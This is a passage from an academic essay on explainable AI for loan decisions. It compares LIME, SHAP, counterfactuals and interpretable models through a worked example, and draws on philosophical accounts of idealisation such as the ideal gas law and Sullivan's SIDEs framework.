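An imperfect explanation can still be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages it wasn't trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation didn't have to be perfect to expose this problem, because the developers could confirm it by looking at the data, but Ana has no data to look at.

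### Ana's surrogate and five other applicants

The surrogate is exactly right about Ana. It does less well on five other people.

| Income | Debt | Real score | Surrogate score | Real decision | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 | Approved | Approved |
| 35 | 5 | 32.5 | 35 | Approved | Approved |
| 35 | 7.5 | 29.4 | 30 | Refused | Approved |
| 45 | 15 | 22.5 | 25 | Refused | Refused |
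| 52 | 15 | 29.5 | 32 | Refused | Approved |

The two agree on three applicants out of five, so the surrogate's fidelity is 60% on this group. In both errors, the surrogate wrongly predicts approval. Its score exceeds the real score by (debt − 10)² ÷ 10, which can't be negative. This is because the graph of the real score against debt bends downwards, and a straight line that touches such a curve lies above it everywhere else. The surrogate will therefore sometimes predict approval for people the lender would refuse, but never predict refusal for people the lender would approve. The fidelity percentage doesn't show this, and it matters a great deal to anybody who uses the explanation to plan another application.

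The percentage also depends on who chooses the test cases. For debts between 9 and 11, the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.1, so a lender that tested it only on people in that range could report a fidelity close to 100%, even though it is 10 points too high for a debt of 20. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that if a model bends sharply even near the person, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and telling the user. Lenders should do this, but the estimate comes from the same weighted samples as the explanation, so it is weak evidence about applicants further away.

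SHAP, the other leading method, divides the difference between Ana's score and an average prediction among her features. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that Babic and colleagues illustrate with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs $10 and Bob adds $10 by joining. If Bob calls it, it costs $15 and Alice adds $5. Alice's share is the average of her two amounts, $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP likewise averages what each feature adds to the prediction over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that only one way of adding up contributions has three properties: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. They show that LIME's usual settings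 violate the first or the last.

The proof doesn't determine what to compare Ana with. To keep the sums short, this example uses one typical applicant in place of SHAP's average. If this person earns 45 and owes 5, Ana scores 17.5 points less, of which 10 are due to her income and 7.5 to her debt. If the typical applicant earns 40 and owes 2, Ana's income accounts for 5 points and her debt for 9.6. Her main problem is therefore her income in the first comparison and her debt in the second, and both answers are correct. People may also find such figures hard to use. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, cites a study in which SHAP explanations confused participants with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning and didn't improve their performance at classifying cases.

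### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by having decision-makers use interpretable models. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. On structured data with meaningful features, an interpretable model can usually perform as well as an opaque one.
2. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model is wrong in some cases, and we can't tell which.
3. If we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the model either.
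4. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.
5. So when the stakes are high, decision-makers should use an interpretable model wherever one performs equally well.

For the second premise, she imagines an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A weather forecast with that record would be excellent, because people who use forecasts get a new one every day and benefit from the average. Ana, however, gets one explanation of one refusal, and we know where her surrogate goes wrong only because we also have the true rule. Some philosophers reply instead that a false model can still explain, as idealised models do in science.

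The third premise is the weakest as a general claim, as Babic and colleagues' paracetamol example suggests. If a lender showed that its model had predicted missed payments well for years, that would be some reason to rely on the model's predictions, even if every explanation of them were poor. But this record wouldn't tell Ana why she was refused, so the second premise would still count against using explanations of this kind for her.

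Rudin concedes that the fourth premise asks for real work. Finding the best simple model can be computationally harder than fitting an opaque one, and many organisations have no analysts who know how to do it. The three-rule model that matched COMPAS came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises this total:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

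If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from a Florida county, it found the best list in under a minute. LIME also minimises error plus a penalty for complexity, but it measures error against another model's output, while CORELS measures it against what happened to people. The list CORELS produces can also be used to make the decision directly.

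She also concedes that companies have little reason to do this work, because hardly anyone would pay for each prediction from a model made of three published rules. She therefore considers a legal mandate that would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are, but the lender would still have to try one.

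### How often simple models are good enough

Much of Rudin's evidence for the first premise comes from her own projects. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions. Their most accurate final models were simple.

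More recent work partly supports Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own results, from comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, are about which interpretable method to choose. On the 79 datasets where the task was to sort cases into two groups, as a lender does, no method was consistently best, and the measured properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would perform best. So a lender that tries one simple model and finds it inferior has not shown that simple models in general are inferior. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that require very compact models take much longer to train, which fits Rudin's concession about effort. They judged interpretability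 by structural features such as the size of a decision tree, so their results don't show whether applicants would understand these models.

*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, and its results are more mixed. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets. It equalled XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. These results, reported by the network's own inventors, count against the idea that the simplest models are always good enough. Even a slight difference can affect many people, since one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions a year for a lender with 100,000 applications. Rudin's mandate wouldn't apply when the interpretable model is slightly worse, because it covers only models that perform equally well.

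The main objection to the first premise comes from Babic and colleagues, who argue that an equally good simple model may not exist for images and text. This worry is most pressing for large general-purpose models. A good simple model is more likely to exist when a few quantities capture most of what matters in the data. That seems likely for a loan application with 20 entries, but much less so for a photograph or a page of text. Rudin, however, argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model. But she wrote this in 2018 about her work in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and credit, so her experience is weak evidence about today's large language models.

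The objection limits Rudin's conclusion without refuting it, because she asks for an interpretable model only where an equally good one exists. A lender can't justify using an opaque model on incomes and debts by arguing that interpretable models struggle to recognise faces. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, reaches a stricter conclusion. Unlike Rudin, he thinks that more complex models tend to be more accurate, but he would still limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models, because post hoc explanations are too unreliable for people to contest a decision with. His argument also covers text and images, but it may require giving up accuracy, which Rudin thinks is seldom necessary.

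### Why an outsider can hardly check

It is easier to do without an explanation if we can check the decision itself. Robbins distinguishes AI outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, and he thinks the patient then has no ethical need to know which features of the mole led to the classification. Similarly, when the program AlphaGo made a move that human experts thought strange, the rest of the game showed that it was brilliant.

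A program that picks the best job candidate is different, because even if the person hired does well, somebody else might have done better, and reasonable committees disagree about what makes a candidate good. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals" and discusses loan refusals along with them. Lending is like the mole case only for the loans the lender grants, where it can see whether the borrower repays. It refused Ana, so nobody will find out whether she would have repaid.

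Robbins argues that we need to evaluate the considerations behind outputs of this kind, and that a post hoc explanation can't reliably supply them. He compares such an explanation to a translation. If you know no German and somebody tells you that a German sentence means "have a nice day", you can't judge whether the translation is good. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so according to Robbins nobody understands those patterns well enough to check an explanation of them. He thinks race raises the same problem, because a model might use a combination of features that stands in for race without anyone recognising it.

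This is too pessimistic about one kind of check. You can test a translator without knowing German by giving her requests to pass on and seeing whether the Germans do what you asked. Likewise, the lender or an auditor can run thousands of cases through the opaque model and its surrogate and count the disagreements, as the table above does for five cases. The count measures fidelity, but it doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same considerations as the model, which is what Robbins cares about and what Rudin thinks ProPublica got wrong.

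Ana can't do even this much, because the only case she has is her own. Her refusal fits the true rule, the surrogate and the story about her job equally well. A counterfactual is somewhat easier to test, since she could change her income or debt and apply again, but the burden of testing would fall on her. Refused applicants don't usually know one another, but if she could compare letters with the applicant who earned 35 and owed 7.5 and the one who earned 52 and owed 15, she would discover that the surrogate is false, because it predicts that both got their loans and both were refused.

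Robbins concludes that where interpretability is required, the straightforward remedy is to avoid opaque models. Ana could then follow the rule, though the lender might lose some accuracy. Publishing the rule still wouldn't prove that the lender had used it. A lender could publish income − debt² ÷ 10, decide by something else, and send Ana a refusal letter that fully agrees with the published rule. To catch this, somebody would need access to the lender's records and the authority to rerun its past decisions.

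## How a false model can still explain

Ana's surrogate model describes a lender that takes off 2 points for every thousand of debt, but her real lender doesn't work like that. Rudin would therefore call the explanation wrong. But physicists and biologists also learn from models that misdescribe their subject, and some philosophers think a refused applicant could learn from a false model in the same way.

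### Leaving out, rounding off and misrepresenting

An idealisation deliberately misrepresents something for a purpose such as understanding. An abstraction only leaves things out, and an approximation gets something slightly wrong. Ana's lender could do any of these in a one-sentence letter.

| The letter | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debt counted against you." | Abstracts | It omits her income and the squaring, but it is true |
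| "You owed about 3 thousand too much." | Approximates | The exact figure is 2.93 |
| "We take off 2 points for each thousand of debt." | Idealises | The lender never does this calculation |

The difference between abstracting and idealising can be slight. Suppose the lender's real model uses 200 facts about Ana. A letter that lists only the five most important is an abstraction. But LIME's short formula in effect gives the other 195 a weight of zero. The formula therefore represents them as making no difference, which is an idealisation if they did make a difference.

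Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, draws the line differently. Following the philosopher Arnon Levy, she treats abstraction as a relation between two representations and idealisation as a relation between a model and the world, so a model can do both at once. She adds that the same formula may idealise in one setting and not in another. A simple neural network that treats its inputs as independent misrepresents a disease if the symptoms influence one another, but not if they are independent. Judging whether a formula idealises therefore requires knowledge of the thing it describes, which Ana doesn't have.

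Not every simple falsehood is an idealisation. If a lender blames a refusal on the applicant's short time in her job, which isn't a factor in its rule, the explanation is easy to follow but doesn't help anyone understand the refusal.

### A gas whose molecules never attract one another

The usual example of an idealisation is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas in moles and R a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another at a distance, which is not true of any real gas. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a standard derivation that makes it easy to see where these false assumptions enter.

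1. Physicists add up a quantity over all the states the gas could be in: Z = sum of e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy of a state and k is a constant.
2. If the molecules don't interact, the room available to each one doesn't depend on where the others are. Each of the N molecules then contributes a factor proportional to the volume, so Z = V^N × f(T)^N, where f depends only on temperature.
3. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with volume. That rate is N ÷ V, so P = NkT ÷ V.
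4. Nk and nR are the same number, because they count the same gas in molecules and in moles. So PV = nRT.

The false assumption enters at step 2. Physicists who do without it arrive at a longer equation, called the virial equation:

PV ÷ NkT = 1 + B ÷ V + C ÷ V² + …

B depends on the interactions between pairs of molecules, C on those among three, and so on. Dropping every term after the 1 gives the ideal gas law. In a thin gas, V is large and the dropped terms are tiny, so the law is nearly right even though its picture of the molecules is false.

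The ideal gas law is nearly right for only some gases. The van der Waals equation corrects it for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994 bar. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 49.9 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40.0 bar.

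Ana's surrogate has the same structure. It is her lender's rule without the term that subtracts (debt − 10)² ÷ 10 from the score. That term is negligible for debts close to 10 and large for debts far from it, just as the forces between molecules hardly matter in a thin gas but matter a lot in a compressed one.

### How a falsehood could help

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds of idealisation by what scientists want from them. Galilean idealisation makes a problem solvable, and scientists expect to remove the distortion when they have better mathematics or faster computers. Minimalist idealisation, which some philosophers call Aristotelian, keeps only the factors that give rise to the phenomenon, and scientists have no plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models that contradict one another because no single model does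 everything they need. Weather forecasters, for example, run different models of the same atmosphere.

These kinds describe what scientists do, but they don't explain how a false statement could improve understanding. Michael Strevens argues that the false part marks what makes no difference. A physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero, an obviously false value, to signal that they don't matter to the behaviour she is explaining. For Strevens, understanding why something happens means grasping what made the difference to it, and the idealisation helps by leaving out things that might have made a difference but didn't.

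Catherine Elgin thinks a falsehood can exemplify a real feature, meaning it has the feature and draws attention to it. A paint sample exemplifies a colour, though it is otherwise nothing like a wall. In the ideal gas model, pressure depends on volume and temperature as it does in real thin gases, and the model shows this dependence without other complications. Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and requires only that they be true enough for the context. By that standard, "2 points per thousand" is true enough if Ana wants to know how paying off 500 would change her score, but not if she wants to know what her score would be with no debt.

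Angela Potochnik allows larger falsehoods than Strevens does. Her example is a model of vampire bats, which need to feed every night. Bats that have found food regurgitate blood for others that haven't, which is puzzling if natural selection favours the selfish. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson explained it with a repeated game in which players gain from being selfish in any one round but do better in the long run by helping those who help them. The model falsely assumes that the population is infinite, that the bats reproduce asexually and that they always interact in pairs. Population size and the way bats reproduce do affect which traits spread. According to Potochnik, the modellers removed these influences because they would have hidden the one causal pattern the model was meant to show, the benefit of returning favours.

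Strevens and Potochnik would therefore assess Ana's surrogate differently. The squaring of her debt makes a difference, so on Strevens's account the lender may ignore it only for changes so small that it has no effect on the decision. On Potochnik's account, the lender could leave it out to show the pattern that more debt means a lower score. But the squaring still affects the score, so someone who acts on the pattern needs to know roughly when it will fail.

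### Do post hoc explanations only rationalise?

Critics say that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, reasons offered after the fact as if they had produced the decision. In 2021 Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and two colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" and said that they give people only "ersatz understanding". Babic and Cohen (2023) described the algorithms that generate them as "insincere-by-design". In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher set out what he considers the best version of this objection in order to answer it.

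1. The model that provides the explanation computes something different from the original model.
2. It sometimes disagrees with the original about what the decision should be.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises but rejects the third. LIME produces a weighted sum, while a large neural network computes something far more complicated. The second premise follows from Rudin's point that nobody would need the original model if the explanation always matched it.

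1. Idealised scientific models also work differently from the things they describe, and they also make some false predictions.
2. They nevertheless give people significant understanding.
3. When post hoc explanations succeed, they resemble idealised scientific models in the ways that matter.
4. So they can give people significant understanding in spite of both defects.

The ideal gas law supports the first two steps, and few philosophers of science would deny either. The argument depends mainly on the claim of resemblance, which Fleisher defends by arguing that LIME's falsehoods bring the same benefits as scientists' falsehoods. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They help show what made no difference, as when LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the result. In one well-known case, this revealed that a program was distinguishing wolves from huskies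 by the snow in the background. They also focus the explanation on the patterns people care about. A refused applicant is more likely to manage a small change than a huge one, so it makes sense to describe how the model behaves for cases close to hers.

Fleisher accepts that these benefits are evidence only if the explanation also predicts the original model's answers well, since anybody can invent a simple falsehood. He also accepts that methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered to the same decision, and in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023) he calls this one of the biggest problems they face. He allows that successful explanations may be rare at present. He concludes only that post hoc explanations aren't bound to fail, which could be true even if every applicant in a given year received a bad one.

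One might still object that we can't compare an explanation with an opaque model, because nobody understands the model. Fleisher replies that scientists are in the same position, since they can understand evolution and the climate only through models. The lender is better placed in one respect, because it can test its model on a million imaginary applicants in an afternoon, and nobody can experiment on the climate that way.

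The resemblance is weaker than Fleisher suggests in another respect. The ideal gas law works for nitrogen, helium and many other gases, and physicists have spent a long time finding out where it fails. LIME builds a new formula for each person. Nobody had used Ana's formula before she received it, and its only support is that it matched the lender's model on some made-up applicants. Even if LIME's record shows that it works well on average, it may still have failed for Ana.

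Other recent work mostly accepts that post hoc explanations can be useful, but adds conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) supports their use in scientific research as long as researchers acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and test them rigorously. *Put it to the Test* (2025) likewise argues that they can produce real scientific understanding as part of a wider research process, and that they should be testable. These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory, where the people who receive an explanation can also test it.

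*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that we should treat the results of these methods as causal explanations, not as a decision-maker's reasons, because black-box models don't have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Fleisher's defence is compatible with this, because he describes LIME as giving information about causal patterns. But if both are right, a successful explanation would show Ana what affected her score, but not why anyone thought those factors should affect it.

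How much understanding is enough also depends on the decision. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, Price (2025) would accept less understanding in exchange for better performance in many medical systems. He would not accept this where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, because people then need to know the reasons for a decision.

### When the target is another model

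LIME's formula covers only Ana's neighbourhood. A lender could also fit one simple model to its whole system, and Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that this would serve her better. He compares such models to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. A toy surrogate of the lender's rule might consist of three lines:

- Applicants who owe less than 8 get a loan if they earn at least 33.
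- Applicants who owe 8 to 12 get a loan if they earn at least 40.
- Applicants who owe more than 12 don't get a loan.

With this list, Ana could see at a glance that the lender demands more income from people with more debt. LIME's formula shows that too, but it also suggests that extra debt hurts an application by the same amount at every level of debt. The list has errors too. The lender would approve Ana with an income of 37 and a debt of 8, but according to the list she would still need to earn 40. LIME's formula gets this case right.

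Páez gives the example of Bastani and colleagues, who trained a complicated model to predict which patients were at high risk of type 2 diabetes, then extracted a simple decision tree from it. The tree performed worse than the original model. But people doing tasks such as picking out groups of high-risk patients gave more correct answers with the tree than with a list of rules. A patient could see from the tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking would reduce the predicted risk.

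Páez points out that in science a toy model and a full-scale model usually have the same target, such as a gas, whereas the target of a toy surrogate is another model. He concludes that toy surrogates don't fit the usual kinds of idealisation. They can't be Galilean, because nobody plans to remove their distortions. If the lender kept adding lines to the list until the list was always right, the lender would have rebuilt the model that the list was meant to explain. Páez thinks toy surrogates can't be Aristotelian either, because an Aristotelian idealisation has to pick out the true causes. Researchers often find many simple models that are equally accurate but use different features, and in his view there is no ground truth for choosing between them.

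The argument about Galilean idealisation is convincing, but the other argument goes too far. There may be no single best way to predict who will repay a loan, but there is a fact about how the lender's model uses Ana's debt. If one surrogate uses her debt, another uses her postcode, and both match the model equally well on past cases, the lender can change one of these inputs, hold the other fixed, and see whether the model's score changes. For anyone with access to the model, the truth is easier to find here than in most of science.

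Páez values a toy surrogate for what people can do with it. In his view, someone understands a system when they can use it, predict how it would respond to changes and connect its inputs to things they recognise in the world. He therefore requires a toy surrogate to match the original reasonably well and to pass tests with real users. Such tests are uncommon. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included any.

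He also argues that people need this overall grasp before they can make sense of local explanations. If Ana hears only that an income of 40 would have been enough, she can't tell whether 38 would do if she also paid off some debt. She couldn't tell from the three lines either, but she would see from them that the income she needs depends on her debt.

Explaining the lender's model is also different from explaining why people repay loans. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation doesn't justify conclusions about how the world works without other evidence. They write about science, but the same applies to Ana. A faithful surrogate could establish that debt lowers her score, but not that debt makes people like her less likely to repay.

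### The case that only the true parts help

Sullivan and Khalifa accept that scientists learn from idealised models, but they argue that all the understanding comes from the parts that are at least approximately true. In their view, the false parts are merely conveniences that make calculations easier and some things easier to notice. Their argument has three steps, which the ideal gas law illustrates.

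1. **Downplaying:** They describe what the falsehood contributes. If we assume that molecules don't interact, the sums become easier, and it becomes obvious that the interactions don't matter.
2. **De-idealising:** They obtain the same insight without the falsehood. The virial equation includes the interactions and shows that their effect almost vanishes in a thin gas.
3. **Demythologising:** They ask what would have happened if the accurate account had come out differently. If the extra terms had been large, the ideal gas law would have marked the interactions as irrelevant when they weren't.

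The law is therefore a good guide only because it agrees with something more accurate. Sullivan and Khalifa apply the same steps to models that isolate a single cause, which is close to what Potochnik sees in the bats. In one such model, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined people on a checkerboard who move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are like them. The board ends up segregated, although nobody demanded a neighbourhood of people like themselves. Moving costs nothing in the model and there are no racist laws, whereas Baltimore once had laws that prohibited integration. Later researchers replaced Schelling's assumptions with survey data on people's preferences and still found that preferences contribute to segregation. If they had found that racist institutions and prejudice explained all the segregation, we would have no reason to think that Schelling had identified an actual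 cause.

A defender of idealisation could reply that scientists might never have noticed the truth without the falsehood. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with a deliberately silly example, in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they believe that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to count the belief as a contribution to physics. They add that biases and illusions can be just as noticeable as the results of careful research, so being noticeable isn't a merit in itself.

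They also explain that idealised models seem so enlightening because we confuse understanding a model's content, which they call legibility, with understanding the thing it is about. Many crackpot theories are legible too. They claim that nobody has given an example that requires us to assume falsehoods add to understanding, but they don't claim to have proved that falsehoods never could.

This doesn't refute Fleisher, since an explanation with false parts can still help people through its true ones. But if Sullivan and Khalifa are right, Ana can find the letter clear without understanding the refusal, and the letter's simplicity gives her no reason to believe it. She can learn about the refusal only from the parts that agree with the real model, and somebody has to find out which parts those are. Physicists can use the virial equation to do this, and Ana's lender can use the model itself.

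The lender therefore also needs an excuse for each falsehood, and it often won't have one. "If you owed 3 thousand less, you would have got the loan" is true and no harder to read than "we take off 2 points per thousand". Even the general claim about debt changes from an idealisation to an approximation if the lender adds a few words to state its range: "If your debt changes by up to a thousand, your score changes by about 2 points per thousand."

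Such repairs may not always be possible. If hundreds of inputs affect one another, there may be no short and true description of how the lender treats debt, even for cases close to one person's. Sullivan and Khalifa grant that people can learn only from models they can read, and that sometimes only the idealised model is readable. A defender of idealisation could fairly say that a convenience is very valuable if nobody can do without it. That is a reason to give Ana a simplified explanation, but the lender still has to check it against the model.

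### What the physicist knows and Ana doesn't

A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows from her training that molecules attract one another. She also knows roughly at what pressures the law fails, and she can use a better equation when it does, so the formula doesn't need a warning beside it. Ana, however, may not know that her explanation came from a second model, and the number 2 is given without a range.

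This matters most for the idea that idealisations flag what is irrelevant. Flagging works because any competent user can see that a value is absurd. When a physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero, her colleagues recognise this as a signal that the forces are irrelevant. Ana just gets a letter that doesn't mention the 195 facts about her that LIME gave a weight of zero. She can't tell whether the lender never collected them, ignored them or found that they made no difference in her case. The conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that the right idealisations depend on the audience, and recommends LIME's as simple and legible for people without technical training. The simplicity does help those people, but they are also the least likely to recognise a flag.

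An example that Sullivan takes from the philosopher James Nguyen shows how much the conclusions people draw from a representation depend on what they know about it. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted doesn't look much like him, but a viewer who knows to invert the colours again can draw all the same conclusions about his appearance as from the ordinary photograph. Someone who didn't know this would draw false conclusions from an accurate picture. A surrogate also needs instructions that state what it imitates, near which case, and how far from that case it still works.

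The lender can supply them, because it chose the method and can test the result. If it sends only the formula, Ana may save and pay off the 2.5 thousand the formula suggests, and the lender would still refuse her. This risk is why Sullivan (2024) asks in *SIDEs* how to tell an idealisation from a deceptive explanation.

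## When a simplification misleads the person who relies on it

Suppose Ana trusts the surrogate, which takes off 2 points for each thousand of debt. She needs 5 more points, so she pays off 2.5 thousand and applies again with a debt of 7.5 thousand. Her real score is now 35 − 7.5² ÷ 10 = 29.375, and the lender refuses her again. She needed to reduce her debt to about 7.07 thousand (the square root of 50), so she still has about 430 to pay off.

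If she had sought a pay rise instead, the same surrogate would have given her the right target. It puts the income she needs at 40, and with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 she does score 30. The lender's rule adds one point for each thousand of income, however much the applicant earns, so a straight line fits the effect of income exactly.

A cruder letter would have been safer. "Get your debt down to 7" rounds off the threshold and gives no information about how the lender scores applicants, but with a debt of 7 Ana scores 30.1 and gets the loan. Even "get your debt down to 6" would have got her the loan, though she would have had to save more than necessary, and 6 is more than twice as far from the true threshold as the surrogate's 7.5.

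Whether a distortion does harm therefore depends on what someone uses it for. The surrogate is accurate enough for small changes in Ana's debt, but it fails when she uses it to find the point at which the lender would approve her. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) turns this idea into a method for evaluating how much an explanation could improve a stated decision. When applied to two earlier experiments, the method indicated that explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews but added little to their own ability to tell whether a text was positive or negative.

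### Sullivan's four stages

London's Tube map straightens the tunnels and evens out the distances between stations. This is harmless for a passenger deciding where to change trains but might mislead one deciding whether to walk. Sullivan contrasts the map with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the 5 km limit was later dropped.

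Both the map and the model contain deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood can't distinguish them. Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, has four stages, and an explanation method counts as a successful idealisation only if it meets the standard at each stage and the stages fit together.

1. **Purpose:** What is the explanation for, and what should it be for? The answer might be to help people understand the model, expose bias or tell people how to get a better decision. "Trust", which LIME's inventors gave as their aim, is too vague, because a patient may trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while other people trust a decision only once they understand the reasons for it.
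2. **Idealisation practice:** What kind of distortion does the method introduce, and what justifies it? Sullivan assumes for the sake of the test that these methods aim at minimalist idealisation, which may distort only things that make no difference to the result.
3. **Ideals and rules:** What does the practice value, and how could somebody test for it? Minimalist idealisation values simplicity and picking out the factors that made the difference. A rule turns those values into a test that a method can fail.
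4. **User-facing explanation:** Do the people who receive the explanation understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable? A method can pass every mathematical test and still fail here.

For the third stage, let b be the opaque model and e the model that explains it. Sullivan considers three possible rules.

- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every case x. The two models always give the same answer.
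- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features of a case and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Taking them away leaves the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** P(rule holds for x) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Ana's surrogate fails the map rule because it wrongly predicts approval for some applicants. But it trivially passes the elimination rule, since both it and the short rule use only income and debt, so there is nothing to remove. Elimination checks whether an explanation has the right features but not whether it has the right amounts, and Ana lost out because of an amount. This supports Sullivan's suggestion that a minimalist idealisation may have to satisfy both rules.

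Elimination is also harder to apply than it looks. A tester can't simply delete the debt from a loan application, because the model requires a number there. The tester has to enter zero, an average, or another applicant's figure, and the result may depend on which. Prob might suit a developer looking for bugs, but Sullivan points out that the person affected may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

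She finds that LIME and SHAP fail. In an experiment she cites, the best explanation method only approached 85% agreement with the model it explained, and LIME often did worse, so these methods don't satisfy map. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but other researchers had found that small changes to the input could greatly change the explanation, which suggests that the methods wouldn't reliably pass such a test. Her verdict is qualitative and assumes that these methods aim at minimalist idealisation.

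### True counterfactuals that give bad advice

Counterfactual explanations also fail, which is more surprising because each one is true of the model. Sullivan argues that they still idealise, since someone has to pick a few changes as the ones that matter. They are also meant to serve purposes that can conflict.

Suppose Ana learns that an income of 40 would have been enough. The only better-paid job she can find requires a car, and she buys one on credit, which adds 3 thousand to her debt. With an income of 40 and a debt of 13, she scores 40 − 16.9 = 23.1, down from her original 25. The counterfactual correctly described the model with her debt held fixed, but Ana could raise her income only by taking on more debt.

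In Sullivan's terms, an explanation of how the model works must address how one model relates to another. Advice must also address how the model relates to the world, which requires some knowledge of what causes what in people's lives. She cites a survey that found most research on recourse doesn't aim for this. She allows that methods using probabilities and imperfect causal knowledge might succeed.

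The two purposes also require different content when the most important factor is one that nobody can change. If an applicant's race had made the biggest difference, an explanation of the decision would have to mention it, but a list of feasible changes could not. Sullivan thinks such a list may leave out the main reason as long as the person knows it is advice and not an account of why the decision went against them. In earlier work, she and Philippe Verreault-Julien suggested calling it a recommendation. Researchers often confuse recommendations with explanations. They test their recourse methods by asking whether users understand where the model's cutoff lies, when they should ask whether users could carry out the advice.

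Sullivan's main remedy is to match the methods with a different practice, multiple-models idealisation. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals would then be used together, as a forecaster uses several models of the same weather, and each would not have to meet as high a standard. But somebody would need a rule for combining them when they conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people. She concedes that this remedy might help only engineers who are checking a model.

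Alternatively, these methods may belong to a new practice. Scientists usually idealise to get from particular cases to a general pattern, while LIME distorts the general pattern to focus on one case. Sullivan wonders if this is a "hasty generalization" practice, and insists that anyone who proposes it must justify it and not just declare the methods a success. For Ana, the first stage of the framework is probably the most useful. A lender that had decided its letter was advice about debt would have had an obvious reason to test whether a debt of 7.5 was enough.

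### When explanation methods disagree

Engineers who use several explanation methods have found for years that the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

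The interviewees didn't care much about differences in the raw numbers, which the methods define in different ways. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one helped or hurt. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

If LIME's and SHAP's top five features have four in common, feature agreement is 0.8. Stricter measures count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both.

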